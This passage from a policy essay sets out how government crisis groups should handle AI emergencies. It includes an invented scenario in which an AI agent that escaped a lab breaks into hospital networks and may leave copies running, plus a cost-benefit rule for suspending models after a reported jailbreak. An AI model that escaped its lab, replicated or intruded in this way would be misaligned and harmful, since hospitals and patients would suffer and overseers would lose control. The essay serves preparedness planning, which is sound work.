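A crisis group can avoid some of this by treating the affected lab's engineers as witnesses. They know best how the system works and how to switch it off, so they should answer all the group's questions. They should leave before the group discusses how serious the danger is and what to do about the lab. If a decision depends on something only the engineers have said, an outsider should check it against the logs first.

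Staff from rival labs can usefully repeat a test, but they shouldn't recommend a suspension, since their employer may gain customers from it. Amazon's motives for warning about Fable were hard to judge. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which makes its alarm more credible, but it also develops its own AI models. Officials could not have determined from Amazon's motives whether the claim was true, so they needed to test it.

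People from universities, nonprofits and government research centres should therefore make up most of the members who decide the group's conclusions, even if some of them know the model less well. All members should declare their interests on a one-page form that the government already holds, and agree not to trade while the group is in session. The trading rule matters more than it may seem, because Bitcoin's price fell sharply around the time of the cryptography announcements, and anyone who knew about them a day early could have made a lot of money.

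### An invented incident, hour by hour

At 9pm on a Thursday, a company that runs computer systems for 40 British hospitals reports a break-in. The intruder is trying new routes every few seconds, faster than a person could. The intruder might be a criminal gang using an open-weight model, a foreign state, or an AI agent that has escaped from a lab.

| Time | Questions, and who answers them | Realistic confidence | Decisions that cannot wait |
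|---|---|---|---|
| First report | The company: which systems has the intruder reached? Every frontier lab: are any of your agents outside their limits? | Near certain of a break-in; 60% that an AI agent is responsible; no useful view on whose | Cut the links to hospitals that the intruder has not reached. Tell everyone to keep their logs. |
| Hour 6 | AISI: does this behaviour resemble any model you have tested? Health service: how long can each hospital work on paper? | 80% that it is an AI agent; 25% that it came from a lab, with low confidence | Ask the one lab that can't yet account for its agents to take them off the internet. Brief allies. |
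| Day 1 | The lab's engineers: how many copies are running, and can you stop them? An uninvolved evaluator: do the logs support that answer? | 85% that the lab's agent is responsible; no better than even that it has left no copies elsewhere | Halt the agent. Warn other hospitals and the public. |
| Day 3 | Reservists: are there traces in other networks? Economists and hospital managers: what does each extra day of restrictions cost? | 95% on the source; 75% that nothing is still running; little idea why it happened | Renew, narrow or end each restriction. Choose which hospitals reconnect first. |
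| Week 2 | Outside committee: could this happen at other labs? Anyone who disagreed: what did we get wrong? | High on the order of events; moderate on the cause | Very few. New rules for labs can wait for a proper draft. |

Officials can make the first decision, to cut the links, without knowing who is responsible or having any view on AI, because it protects the other hospitals from a gang, a state or a runaway agent alike. The RAND players were right that most later decisions do depend on the source, so the scientists have to spend their first six hours trying to identify it.

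Six hours into the crisis, the estimated probability that a lab is involved is a guess based on little more than one lab's failure to reply properly, and it could move to 85% or to nearly zero by morning. The chair should still give the minister the estimate, along with that warning. If the chair says only that the source is unknown, the minister will probably make their own guess with less information.

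Surge staff become useful on day three, when people also get tired and stop questioning the first explanation. This is a good time to replace half the group.

### Acting before the experts agree

A minister who waits for consensus in this story does nothing about the lab until Friday evening, and perhaps not until Sunday. The alternative is to compare what a measure costs with what it would prevent. If *p* is the chance that the fear behind a measure is justified, *C* the cost of taking it, and *B* the harm it would prevent if the fear is justified, the government should act when

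*p* × *B* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*B*

The figures below are as invented as the incident.

| Measure | Cost | Harm prevented if the fear is justified | Act above | Estimate at hour 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut links to other hospitals for a day | £2 million | £40 million | 5% | 60% that the intruder would spread |
| Take one lab's agents off the internet for a day | £10 million | £50 million | 20% | 25% that a lab's agent is responsible |
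| Take the lab's public model offline for a week | £300 million | £400 million | 75% | 25%, as above |

At hour six, although most of its experts think the lab is probably innocent, the government should take the first two measures but not the third. New evidence can then change *B* as much as *p*. By day one the estimate of *p* has reached 85%, which would seem high enough to justify the third measure, taking the public model offline, if *B* had stayed the same. But the logs now show that the agent was an internal one, so taking the public model offline would prevent almost nothing.

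The American decision on Fable went wrong mainly on *B*. Even if officials were right that the jailbreak worked, removing Fable would prevent very little if attackers could get the same help from a dozen other models. Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks starts with this point, scoring how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools. It also scores how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily other people could find it. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so a government should decide for itself which score justifies a restriction.

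If a government takes a lab's agents offline whenever the estimated probability of harm is 25%, three out of four alarms will be false. Over 20 alarms, it would spend £200 million and prevent £250 million of harm, a net benefit of £50 million. But each false alarm also does damage that is hard to value in money. Labs report the next incident later, hospitals take the next warning less seriously, and ministers stop listening to the scientists who raised the alarm. If that damage is worth more than about £3.3 million for each of the 15 false alarms, the policy's costs exceed its benefits.

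Fable's users lost the model for nearly three weeks, and the new filter blocks more harmless requests during routine coding than the old one did. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also on hold when Fable returned.

The swine flu scare of 1976 shows how governments can reduce the harm from false alarms. After an outbreak at an American army base killed one soldier, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. About 45 million people had the vaccine, the epidemic never came, and a small number of those vaccinated developed a paralysing nerve disorder. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the next administration in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), criticised officials for treating making the vaccine and giving it to people as a single decision. Production had to start immediately because it took months, but officials could have waited for a second outbreak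 before vaccinating anyone.

The same split works for AI. A government can draft the order to suspend a model and get the hospitals' backup systems running well before it decides to use either. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* applies a similar test to longer-term policy, favouring measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risk proves unlikely. Every emergency measure should expire after a fixed time, say 72 hours, unless the chair advises in writing that the evidence still supports it. The order should name the test result that would end it sooner. On 12 June, that result might have been that weaker models could do the same thing.
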